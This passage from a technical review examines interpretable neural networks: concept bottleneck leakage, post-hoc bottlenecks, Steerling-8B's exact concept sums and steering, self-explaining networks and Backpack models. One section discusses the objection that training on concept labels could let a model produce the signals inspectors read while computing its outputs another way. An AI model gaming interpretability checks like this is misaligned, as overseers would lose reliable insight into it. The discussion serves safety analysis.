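Hard concepts usually lower accuracy somewhat. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) reports a small drop on the bird photos, from 67.5% with soft concepts to 67.3% with hard ones, and a slightly larger drop on everyday images in 100 classes, from 39.3% to 38.0%. Park's own model keeps the concepts hard but lets them depend on one another. It assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of several unlabeled groups, and each group has its own typical combination of concepts.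 When a person corrects one concept, the groups that fit the correction become more likely and the other concepts shift accordingly. The model classifies 72.4% of the birds correctly.

Park's model passes many possible combinations of concepts through its linear head and averages the resulting probabilities. The final prediction therefore has no single exact sum, although each combination has its own.

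Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Ordinary training requires the concept to be predictable from the activation, and an activation that encoded the whole image would satisfy this. They add the reverse requirement, that the activation be predictable from the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the activation toward 3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent, with some random noise added. Crows and other birds with black wings should then get the same value on average. This directly addresses the problem of names, but it doesn't constrain what causes the activation, because a network that infers black wings from a black head can meet the new requirement perfectly.

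Concept embedding models go the other way and give each concept more room. The network computes two vectors for a concept, v⁺ for when it is present and v⁻ for when it is absent, and the head receives the mixture

c × v⁺ + (1 − c) × v⁻

where c is the concept activation. A person can still correct c. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but Parisini and colleagues argue that they do so by leaking, since the vectors depend on the input and can hold a great deal about the answer. Even with a linear head and an exact sum, a concept's contribution would depend on two vectors with no readable meaning as well as on c.

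### A defense of leakage

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against eliminating all leakage, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. For example, if nobody has labeled the concept "scales", a model that uses only the labeled concepts will be bad at recognizing reptiles, and users tend to reject inaccurate models even when they are readable. The missing information therefore has to reach the head some other way. On this view, leakage is "benign" if it supplies what the labeled concepts lack and stays separate from the part of each concept that a person would correct.

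To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the model's error on the answer when all its concepts are set to their true values. Minimizing this error pushes the head to read each concept from the place where corrections are made.

The main test used the bird photos with only 22 labeled concepts. One model also had 500 unlabeled activations, so it could leak freely. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra activations. The leaky model predicted the concepts about as well as the other model and responded better to corrections. Both heads are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models, nearly as many as in two non-leaky models trained from different starting points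 (4.5). Without the new training term, the overlap was 2.0.

This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally interpretable, because the comparison covers only the largest individual weights, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. Since the unlabeled activations raise accuracy by 26 percentage points, they presumably determine the outcome for many photos. They are much like the leftover term in Steerling-8B, and a user who saw only the named contributions would often be unable to tell why the model chose one species.

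Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a non-leaky model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point seems too hasty, because the non-leaky model's named contributions do account for its own score, even though it lacks concepts that matter for recognizing birds. It is still reasonable to prefer the leaky model for its accuracy, but its named concepts explain a smaller share of what it does.

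### Where in the image a concept comes from

Leakage concerns the information an activation carries, so removing all of it would not reveal what produced the activation. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for the source with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a given activation. The maps highlighted the entire bird for "wing pattern" and did not pick out the leg for "leg color". This happened with joint training and also with independent training, which avoids most leakage.

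Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may be badly suited to the task. One of the methods they used was Integrated Gradients, which is among the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues proved to be unreliable guides to how a model responds to changes. It is better evidence to change the image and see what happens, which is what Raman and colleagues did. They measure whether an activation depends on anything outside the concept's own region in three ways:

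- The worst-case measure searches for the change outside the region that shifts the activation most. Raman and colleagues call the result "locality leakage", although it concerns causes and not leakage in the sense used above.
- The natural-variation measure compares real images in which the concept has the same true value and takes the largest difference between their activations.
- The masking measure covers either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept and compares the effects.

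On the artificial images of squares and triangles, the worst-case measure gave a shift of more than 0.9 for seven-layer backbones with perfect concept accuracy. Shallower backbones tended to have smaller shifts, but the shift was at least 0.4 at every depth. Depth seemed to cause the larger shifts, since the seven-layer backbones did no better when all the backbones had the same number of weights. In a simpler type of network, width mattered more. Stopping training early, penalizing large weights and training on deliberately altered images all failed to solve the problem without reducing accuracy.

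These numbers could make the problem look worse than it is. When Raman and colleagues masked parts of the same artificial images, covering a shape changed the seven-layer backbone's activation for that shape by 0.500, while covering a different shape changed it by only 0.052. Under this cruder change, the backbone depended mostly on the right part of the image. The worst-case measure shows that a pattern designed to fool the backbone could do so from elsewhere in the image, which is a common weakness of neural networks.

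The results on bird photos are more worrying, because masking the wrong part mattered about as much as masking the right one. The way the birds were labeled helps to explain these results, including the model's prediction of tail color with the tail hidden. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". The label for tail color therefore records the usual tail color of the species, which a network can learn just as well from the head, even in photos where no tail is visible. The failure is partly that the label's name is misleading. In the photos of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects in the particular photo, the right region mattered somewhat more.

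Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make this kind of shortcut possible. Suppose that s clues from other concepts each point to the right value with an error of at most α, and that each is present in at least a fraction β of images. Then some predictor that ignores the concept's own region has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues that are each wrong 2% of the time and present in 30% of images, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or just under 5%. Such a predictor would be hard to detect by testing concept accuracy. The theorem shows only that one exists, and training might not produce it.

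The natural remedy is to train on more varied combinations of concepts, so that one concept no longer predicts another. When Raman and colleagues included more of the combinations found in their datasets, the natural-variation measure fell. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for both sets of photos. The drop is encouraging, but the measure does not hold the concept's own region fixed, so two red fruits of different shades could produce different activations without any influence from the background.

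Raman and colleagues also recommend concept embeddings and a probabilistic variant of them, but their own results give mixed support. On the artificial shapes, embeddings reduced the worst-case shift from 1.0 to 0.72, but masking the wrong shape had almost the same effect as masking the right one (0.355 against 0.380). On the birds, all activations became less sensitive to masking, and masking the right region still had no more effect than masking a wrong one. The best result came from the probabilistic variant on everyday scenes, where masking the right region had three times the effect of masking a wrong one (0.024 against 0.008), though both effects were tiny. Adding a path around the bottleneck, which other researchers have used against leakage, did not help.

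### Post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks

Labeling every training image with a hundred concepts is expensive, so many newer models keep an existing backbone fixed and learn only a small layer that converts its hidden state into concept activations, followed by a linear head. These are post-hoc bottlenecks. Their concept labels come either from a separate set of labeled images or from a vision-language model, which scores how well a phrase fits an image. Researchers call models that use the second source label-free, and a language model often writes the list of concepts as well.

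In these models, the concept names can have no connection to the activations. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, built label-free bottlenecks whose "concepts" were random strings such as "yeoxs", or terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a task with 100 kinds of object. One could write any of these predictions as an exact sum and report the contribution of each "concept", including strings like "yeoxs".

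Tapli and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. If h is the hidden state, A the matrix that converts it into concepts, and B the matrix of the linear head, then

output scores = B(Ah) = (BA)h

The two steps together form a single linear map from the hidden state to the scores. Given enough different concepts, B can undo A, so the model can reproduce an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues put a simple nonlinear step inside the layer that computes the concepts, so that accuracy depends on whether the listed concepts are relevant. This makes accuracy more informative but does not show that each activation matches its name.

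Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) checked that match directly in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained several post-hoc bottlenecks to sort artificial images of single objects into 36 classes. The objects differ in shape, color and texture, and the true concepts are known because the images are artificial. They then replaced each trained head with a fixed one that uses the correct rule to map concepts to classes. If the activations represent the concepts they are named after, the fixed head should do as well as the trained one.

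| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained head | Classes correct, fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

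The trained heads classified nearly every object correctly, even where the concepts were so bad that applying the correct rule to them did little better than guessing (about 3% accuracy). The heads had learned to use whatever information the activations contained.

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two reasons the concepts go wrong. The first is that a concept learned on one kind of image may not carry over to another, as when a network learns "striped" from abstract patterns and then has to find it on small objects. The second is that the labels contain systematic mistakes, as when a vision-language model labels a boat as present whenever it detects water. Random mistakes do much less harm because they tend to cancel out in training, which is why the model trained with 25% random errors still learned its concepts almost perfectly.

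Both reasons concern names, and the fixed head is a good test for them where true concept labels exist. But it can't detect a wrong cause, because a backbone that always inferred the right tail color from the bird's head would get a perfect score. Label-free bottlenecks do no better on causes. When Raman and colleagues tested one on the bird photos, covering the relevant part of the bird changed its activations by 0.053, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.052.

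## Steerling-8B: exact concept contributions in a language model

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights that applies the concept bottleneck to text, in February 2026. It has a concept module between the backbone and the output head, so the logit for any word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a leftover term. Unlike a post-hoc bottleneck, the module is there from the start of training, so the backbone can adapt to it.

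Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks, called masks, and fills them in over many steps, beginning with the one it can predict most confidently. In training, masks replace some of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, chose this design partly because it trains the model on inputs with missing tokens. Replacing an input token with a mask therefore produces a kind of input the model was trained on.

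### Where the concepts come from

No list of concepts existed for general text, so Madsen and colleagues made one. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each and had a language model attach 10 to 15 short tags to each chunk. They then clustered the tags, threw out poor clusters and named the rest. Guide Labs' *Atlas* reports 33,732 resulting concepts, most of them topics, though some describe tone. Madsen and colleagues also trained a smaller network to recognize the concepts and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

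The labels are therefore another network's predictions. If that network makes systematic mistakes, Steerling learns them as part of the concept. Systematic mistakes did the most harm in the experiments of Schmalwasser and colleagues.

To check the names, the researchers showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate possible names from 1 to 5. The names in the library averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and deliberately wrong names from related topics 2.72 or less. These ratings are good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but they don't test the model, because the library existed before the model did.

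### From hidden state to logit

For each position in the text, the module does the following:

1. It takes the last hidden state, h, from the backbone.
2. One small network turns h into an activation between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 known concepts. Another does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and take whatever meaning training gives them.
3. Each concept has its own learned vector, as long as h. The module multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results, which gives a known part, k, and an unknown part, u.
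4. It computes the leftover term, e = h − k − u.
5. It passes k + u + e to the output head.

The head is linear. If w is its list of weights for one token, and a dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up, then

logit = k·w + u·w + e·w

The first two terms are sums over concepts, and each concept contributes its activation times (its vector · w). In the later stages of training, Madsen and colleagues limited the module to the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, so a logit has at most 160 concept contributions plus the leftover.

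Suppose the model is filling the blank in "my landlord kept my ___" and the known concept "tenant-landlord law" has an activation of 0.8. If its vector gives 2.5 when multiplied with the weights for "deposit", it contributes 2.0 to that token's logit. Let all the other concepts together contribute 1.0 and the leftover 0.5. The logit is 3.5. (The concept is real and the numbers are made up.)

### What training rewards

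The main training objective is to restore the masked tokens. Three further losses shape the concepts:

- **The concept loss** compares the known activations with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once. If a chunk has three masked tokens with activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.
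- **The reconstruction loss** trains the unknown part to equal whatever remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labeled concepts. If it succeeded perfectly and the known activations matched the labels, the leftover would be zero.
- **The independence loss** penalizes linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they do not encode the same thing twice, though uncorrelated quantities can still share information.

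Training also weakens the leftover directly through dropout, which sets a random share of it to zero. The share was 10% in the main training run and 30% in mid-training, a shorter follow-up run on 150 billion tokens. Early in training, the head mostly received the true concept labels instead of the model's estimates, partly to prevent leakage. By the end of mid-training, it received only the estimates.

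### Why the sum is always exact

Substituting the definition of the leftover into the sum that the head receives gives

k + u + e = k + u + (h − k − u) = h

When the leftover is included, the concepts cancel, so the head receives the same hidden state h as it would without a concept module, and the logit is h·w. If all 134,928 concept vectors were replaced with random numbers, the leftover would change to compensate, every logit would stay the same, and the new contributions would still add up exactly to the logit. One could also get an equally exact sum from an ordinary language model by attaching any list of vectors to it and calling the difference the leftover.

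So the exactness of Steerling's sum is not evidence that the model uses its concepts. That evidence has to come from what the losses achieved and from how little the leftover matters. While the whole leftover is present, changing a concept does not change what the head receives, so training on text prediction does not improve the concepts. Dropout matters because it deletes part of the leftover, and better concepts then lead to better predictions.

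Madsen and colleagues find that adding the module to a language model makes predictions slightly worse, and that this effect does not grow with the amount of computation used in training. The cancellation may also help explain why the effect is so small, since the head can still use everything in h.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which the module passes only k + u to the head. That sum is also exact, but anything the concepts miss is lost, so a poor set of concepts would make the model predict badly. Good predictions would therefore show that the known and unknown concepts together carry the information the model needs, but not that the names are right, as the bottlenecks built on random strings showed.

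### The five conditions

Madsen and colleagues do not rest their case on exactness alone. They call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of attribution and a given set of interventions, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness.** The quantities in the attribution take part in computing the output.
2. **Agreement.** As before, the attribution predicts what an intervention does.
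3. **Validity.** As before, training covered the resulting states.
4. **Interpretation.** The description of each quantity says accurately what it encodes.
5. **Coverage.** The quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest.

A leaking concept fails the interpretation condition even if it meets the first three. The definition sets no conditions for the backbone, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this: "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

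Nativeness is a weaker condition than it sounds, because Steerling meets it even when the leftover subtracts the concepts back out. The other four conditions together therefore matter more.

The best evidence for interpretation is the model's AUC of 96.2% at detecting known concepts in new text, reported in Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026). In another test, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits a concept's vector raises most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 after mid-training. That is encouraging, since no loss in the main training run directly rewarded this match, but many concepts' vectors could still promote unrelated words.

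The reported concept loss of 0.002 is harder to interpret because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If a typical chunk contained ten concepts, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.003.

### How much of a logit comes from concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage with a number they call concept contribution. For each predicted token, it is

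(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |e·w|)

where the bars mean that minus signs are ignored. The average over held-out text was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after a final stage that taught the model to follow instructions.

It would be a mistake to read 0.876 as "named concepts explain 88% of the output". The figure counts the unknown concepts as well, and since it adds up absolute values, two large contributions that cancel each other raise it. Here are two candidate tokens for the same blank, with made-up numbers:

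| Token | Known | Unknown | Leftover | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | +3.0 | −2.9 | +0.3 | 0.4 | 95% |
| "rent" | +3.0 | −2.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |

For "keys", the metric attributes 5.9 of 6.2, or 95%, to the concepts. But the known and unknown concept contributions nearly cancel, so the leftover supplies 0.3 of the net 0.4. The leftover also accounts for the entire amount by which the "keys" logit exceeds the other logit.

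The average does not show how often this happens in Steerling. One warning sign is that the overlap between the known and unknown parts, measured by the independence loss, rose from 1.546 to 2.863 in the final stage, while concept contribution also rose. Reporting the contributions to the difference between the two most likely tokens, with the known concepts shown separately, would be more informative.

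Removing the leftover is a more direct test, and Guide Labs' researchers have published three results that bear on it:

- Ismail and colleagues trained models in three sizes without a leftover. Their average scores on five benchmarks were close to those of ordinary models.
- Madsen and colleagues later compared designs with and without the leftover in models of about 1 billion weights. Leaving it out brings concept contribution to 1.0 by definition, but the model lost enough capability that they decided to keep it.
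- For the release post, Guide Labs took the finished 8-billion-weight model and removed its leftover. This had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

The last two results seem to conflict, but they come from different experiments. In one, the models had to learn without a leftover. In the other, a larger model learned with a leftover that was removed afterwards, and dropout had already prepared the model to work without parts of it. Guide Labs also uses mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, where the model only has to rank the right answer above a few others, so small errors in the logits may not affect the score. The most likely explanation is that the concepts carry most of the information Steerling needs for such tests, but the leftover still matters for predicting text in general.

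The unknown concepts are trained to capture everything in h that the labels don't cover. Some have a clear meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode. But people chose these names after looking at what the concepts respond to, so the names need the same checks as those in any post-hoc method.

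The 101,196 unknown concepts are also not all independent. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues build the vectors for these concepts from only 256 basic directions. Many different combinations of unknown concepts therefore add up to the same vector, which is all the head receives. A list of the top unknown concepts correctly shows which activations the module computed, but a quite different set of concepts could have produced the same logits.

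### Editing a concept at the bottleneck

The linear head helps most with agreement. As with the cherry head, the sum exactly predicts the effect of changing a concept activation if everything else stays fixed. Such edits are also reasonably valid, because during much of training the head received true labels (0 or 1) instead of the model's estimates.

"Everything else" includes the leftover, however, and the leftover depends on the concepts by definition. In the landlord example, setting "tenant-landlord law" to zero can have three different results:

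| Treatment of the leftover | Logit for "deposit" after the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its old value | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Recompute it | 3.5 | 0 |
| Leave it out | 1.0 | −2.5 |

The edit produces the change of 2.0 that the sum implies only if the leftover keeps its old value, because a leftover recomputed by the module adds back exactly what the edit removed.

The code released with the model has a setting that keeps the leftover in ordinary use. Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the guide to that code, shows the leftover going to the head as a "small correction term". When a user edits a known concept, the code drops the leftover, so comparing the logits before and after mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of losing the leftover. A proper test of the prediction must leave the leftover out of the unedited run as well. When a user edits only unknown concepts with the setting on, the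 code computes the leftover after the edit, so the edit has no effect on the output. A few lines of code could fix both problems by storing the old leftover, but the problems show that a sum can be exact for every token and still lead to a wrong prediction about an intervention.

Suppressing a concept in practice takes more than setting it to zero. A concept's vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting the vector raises the logits it had lowered. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now penalize only the tokens whose logits the vector raises. The effect on the logits is still exactly predictable. However, the size of the penalty does not depend on whether the concept is active, so this step works much like a penalty on a fixed list of words.

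### Steering from earlier layers

To make Steerling write about a concept, Madsen and colleagues usually intervene before the output head. They scale the concept's vector and add it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onward. The later layers process the altered hidden state nonlinearly, so one cannot predict the result from the sum at the output head and has to run the model to see it.

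At first this method, called injection, worked poorly. For about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers injected the concept's vector. They explain that training had not included such injections, which means the intervention failed their own validity condition. The injected vector could still affect the text, because anything in the last hidden state reaches the head. But in the sum, that effect would have appeared under other concepts or in the leftover.

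During mid-training, they therefore taught the model to react to concepts by injecting them in four short phases and adding two losses. The "respond" loss rewards a high activation for the injected concept, and the "express" loss rewards putting probability on words typical of it.

To measure the result, they had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens under each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the concept appeared and one for quality. The harmonic mean of the two scores is high only if both scores are high.

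| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, injection | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, injection | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Injection made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Even after mid-training, injection's combined score was slightly below prompting's score on the earlier model, and mid-training might well have improved prompting too. The steering phases account for only part of the gain. In a smaller experiment with 10 billion tokens of mid-training, the score reached 1.088 without the steering phases and 1.189 with them.

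The improvement is also limited as evidence about interpretability. After training on the "respond" loss, an injected concept activates because the researchers rewarded that activation. This is useful for control, but it does not show that the concept plays the same role when the model generates text without an injected concept.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, reports a larger test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts each. Injection raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The linear path from concepts to logits makes edits at the bottleneck predictable, and Nguyen says this of interventions in general. But the injections in this test pass through the nonlinear layers first, so the scores support only a much looser prediction, that injection will usually push the text in the intended direction.

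Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies concept control to safety. On prompts that ask for harmful content, concept control cut the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. One of the two methods copies the concept activations for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes them on the harmful prompt. This shows that the activations strongly influence the output, but it is poor evidence that the concepts are named correctly, since copying a whole pattern can produce a refusal whatever the individual concepts mean. Guide Labs say they have only begun to test how reliable the approach is.

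### The worry about training on concept labels

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the use of concept labels in training. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the right signal while computing its outputs in some other way. Steerling might then look interpretable even though its concepts have no causal effect on its outputs.

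Guide Labs answers that the concepts lie on the path to the output, and that each concept's effect on any logit can be calculated. This is a good reply to the strongest version of the objection. A probe, a classifier that reads a concept from a hidden state, can be accurate even if the model ignores that concept. In Steerling, changing a concept's activation changes the output, provided that the leftover stays fixed.

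The reply does not rule out a milder version of the objection. Since the concepts and the leftover add up to h, the backbone could use one part of h to meet the concept loss and another to choose its words. The sum would still be exact, but the unknown concepts and the leftover would mostly determine the output. Dropout discourages the model from using the leftover this way, and the release test suggests that it mostly does not. Neither does much to favor known concepts over unknown ones. The missing experiment is to delete the unknown concepts as well as the leftover and see how much the known concepts can do by themselves.

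### What the sum leaves out

Even if "tenant-landlord law" really did add 2.0 to the logit for "deposit", a user might still ask why the concept was active. Ismail and colleagues suggest using Integrated Gradients to trace the activation back to the prompt. The method gradually moves each input token from a mask to its actual value and adds up how strongly the concept's activation responds along the way.

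The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers this method too, but Madsen and colleagues argue that it works better in Steerling because the model was trained on masked text. They are right about the two ends of the path, but the steps between are mixtures of a mask and a token, which don't occur in that training. A simpler test is to mask "landlord", run the model again and see whether the concept's activation falls. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution this way, as the change in a logit when a mask replaces a token, but they compute it with Integrated Gradients. Masking one word at a time can also miss a word's influence, because "landlord" and "lease" might each be enough to activate the concept.

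Each sum also covers only one token, whereas people usually want an explanation of a passage. Madsen and colleagues add up a concept's contributions over all the tokens in a chunk. The total is exact, but it leaves out how each token affects the ones chosen later. Each token that Steerling fills in becomes part of the input for the next step. If it writes "Paris" early on, a concept for French geography may become active and raise the logit for "Seine" several steps later. The sum for "Seine" will include the French geography concept, but it will not show that the concept was active because Steerling had written "Paris".

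The order of the choices also matters. When Madsen and colleagues run Steerling on benchmarks, each step fills only the position where the model is most confident, so a block of 64 tokens takes 64 passes through the whole network. Selecting that position requires comparing the probabilities at all the remaining positions, and the sum for a single logit does not include that comparison. To find out whether "Paris" led to "Seine", one would have to replace "Paris" with another city and let the model write the rest again.

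## Self-explaining networks and Backpack models: linear sums with weights set by a network

In Steerling-8B, the head's weights are the same for every input, and the opaque part is the network that computes the concepts. Some models reverse this arrangement by adding up simple items, such as the measurements in a patient's record or fixed vectors for the words in a sentence, with weights that a network sets for each input. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, relates several such models to varying-coefficient models, an older kind of regression whose coefficients depend on other variables.

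### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression and let the coefficients depend on the input x:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₙ(x)hₙ(x)

Here f(x) is the score for one output, each h is a feature of the input, and each θ is the weight on that feature. In the simplest version, the features are the raw inputs. For images, where single pixels mean little, a small network learns a few concepts to use as features instead. Most of the computation happens in a second network, which computes the weights.

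Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. A network that computes the score 5 × x₁ × x₂ illustrates why. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the score is 10. The table gives three rules for setting the weights and shows what each sum implies about other inputs if the weights stay fixed at their values for (1, 2).

| Rule | Weights at (1, 2) | Contributions | Implied score at (1, 3) | Implied score at (2, 2) |
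|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: θ₁ = 5x₂, θ₂ = 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 + 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B: θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 5x₁ | 0 and 5 | 0 + 10 | 15 | 10 |
| C: see below | 2 and 4 | 2 + 8 | 14 | 12 |
| True score | | | 15 | 20 |

All three sums are exact, but they differ on which input matters. Rule A gives x₂ no credit, because x₂ acts only through the weight on x₁.

Rule C is the most general. It sets

θ₁ = f(x) × x₁ / (x₁² + x₂²) and θ₂ = f(x) × x₂ / (x₁² + x₂²)

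If you multiply each weight by its input and add the results, the fractions cancel and leave f(x). This works for any function f, except where both inputs are zero. So if the weights can vary freely, we learn nothing about what a model computes from knowing that it has this form.

### The stability penalty

When the input changes slightly, the score changes in two ways:

change in f ≈ sum of θ × (change in h) + sum of h × (change in θ)

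Someone who reads the contributions as if the weights were constant sees only the first part, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalize the second part during training. For each training input, they compute the slopes of f with respect to the input, subtract the slopes that constant weights would give, and take the length of the difference. The training loss is the prediction error plus λ times this length.

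In the example, the true slopes at (1, 2) are 10 and 5. Rule A has weights of 10 and 0, so its penalty is 5. The penalty is 10 for rule B and about 8.1 for rule C. No weights that produce the right score can bring it below about 4.5, so training would have to change the function itself to reduce it further. The penalty thus makes the sum informative by ruling out functions that a sum with nearly constant weights would describe badly.

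However, the penalty can be zero even when the explanation has changed, if one weight rises while another falls and their effects on the score cancel. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the penalty a proxy for their goal of giving similar inputs similar weights, and they test for that separately. For each input, they search for the nearby input that changes the weights most, relative to the change in the features. By this measure, their networks' explanations were much more stable than those from SHAP and other methods that explain a model after training. On the COMPAS data, two people who differed only in race got more consistent explanations with the penalty than without it.

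Any loss of accuracy was small. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.1% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one, and on some other datasets the penalty improved accuracy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also test faithfulness by setting a feature's weight to zero and comparing the drop in the predicted probability with that weight. They consider this more reliable than blacking out pixels, and it does avoid inputs unlike any in training. But it removes one term from the sum and leaves the other weights alone, so the test is as easy to pass as setting "red" to zero in the cherry classifier. A harder test would remove the feature from the input, which would make the network recompute every weight.

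### Stable weights on unstable concepts

Stable weights do not guarantee a stable explanation when the features are learned too. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then searched for small changes to an image that would alter its concepts but not its label. In one case, the network still classified an altered 9 as a 9, but its concept activations came to resemble those of a 2. Across the test set, an altered image's concepts were typically closer to those of a different digit than the concepts of two ordinary images of the same digit are to each other.

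The weights hardly moved, which surprised Zheng and colleagues, who do not explain it. The stability measure would miss this failure because it divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so a large change in the concepts improves the score. Zheng and colleagues also fooled a model with constant weights, which is therefore perfectly stable by this measure.

These inputs are adversarial, so they provide little evidence about how often explanations go wrong in ordinary use. The attack also can't work when the features are the raw inputs, because changing a feature then means changing the input by the same amount.

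### A new regression for each record

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a method for tabular data that keeps the raw inputs as features and makes the weights easier to check. The method first fits a linear model to a large pretrained network's predictions on the whole dataset. For each new record, it uses the network's internal vectors to find the most similar training records, then fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those records. The final weights are the sum of the two models' coefficients. Across 386 evaluations, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the pretrained network.

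Here a reader can at least list the records behind a prediction and repeat the regression. But Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the contributions still don't show how a feature affects the choice of records or the fitted coefficients. If a patient's blood pressure were higher, the network might select different patients for comparison, and the weight on age could change.

### Backpack language models

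Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, apply the same arrangement to text. Each token in the vocabulary has 16 sense vectors, which stay fixed once training is over. To predict the next token, the model takes the sense vectors of every token so far, multiplies each by a weight that is never negative, adds them up and passes the total to a linear head. If w is the head's list of weights for one candidate token, then

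logit = sum over all senses of (weight × (sense vector · w))

The product in the inner brackets does not depend on the context, so one can look up which tokens any sense vector promotes. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", another "replication", and a third "settled". Nobody labeled these senses, and they don't correspond to dictionary meanings.

A transformer computes the weights from the whole text. In the largest model, this transformer has 124 million parameters and the sense vectors add 46 million. The full model predicts web text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters, but scores lower on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%).

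Suppose, with made-up numbers, that sense 10 of "CEO" scores 4 for "he" and 1 for "she", and has a weight of 0.5 after "The CEO believes that". It then adds 2.0 to the logit for "he" and 0.5 to the logit for "she", a gap of 1.5. In another sentence, its weight might be 0.2 and the gap 0.6. The gap can shrink to zero, but this sense can never add more to "she" than to "he", because a Backpack's weights are never negative. Self-explaining networks don't guarantee this, because their weights can change sign.

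### What editing the senses achieved

The transformer does not use the sense vectors to compute the weights, so editing a sense vector leaves all the weights for a given text unchanged. There is also no leftover term that could offset the edit, as there can be in Steerling. The sum therefore gives the exact change in the next token's logits. But once the edit causes the model to pick a different token, the transformer computes new weights for the longer text.

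Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession words, such as "nurse" and "CEO", carries a gender stereotype. They measured bias using short prompts with one profession word each. For each prompt, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the less likely one, then averaged these ratios, so an unbiased model would score 1.

| Model and edit | Ratio |
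|---|---|
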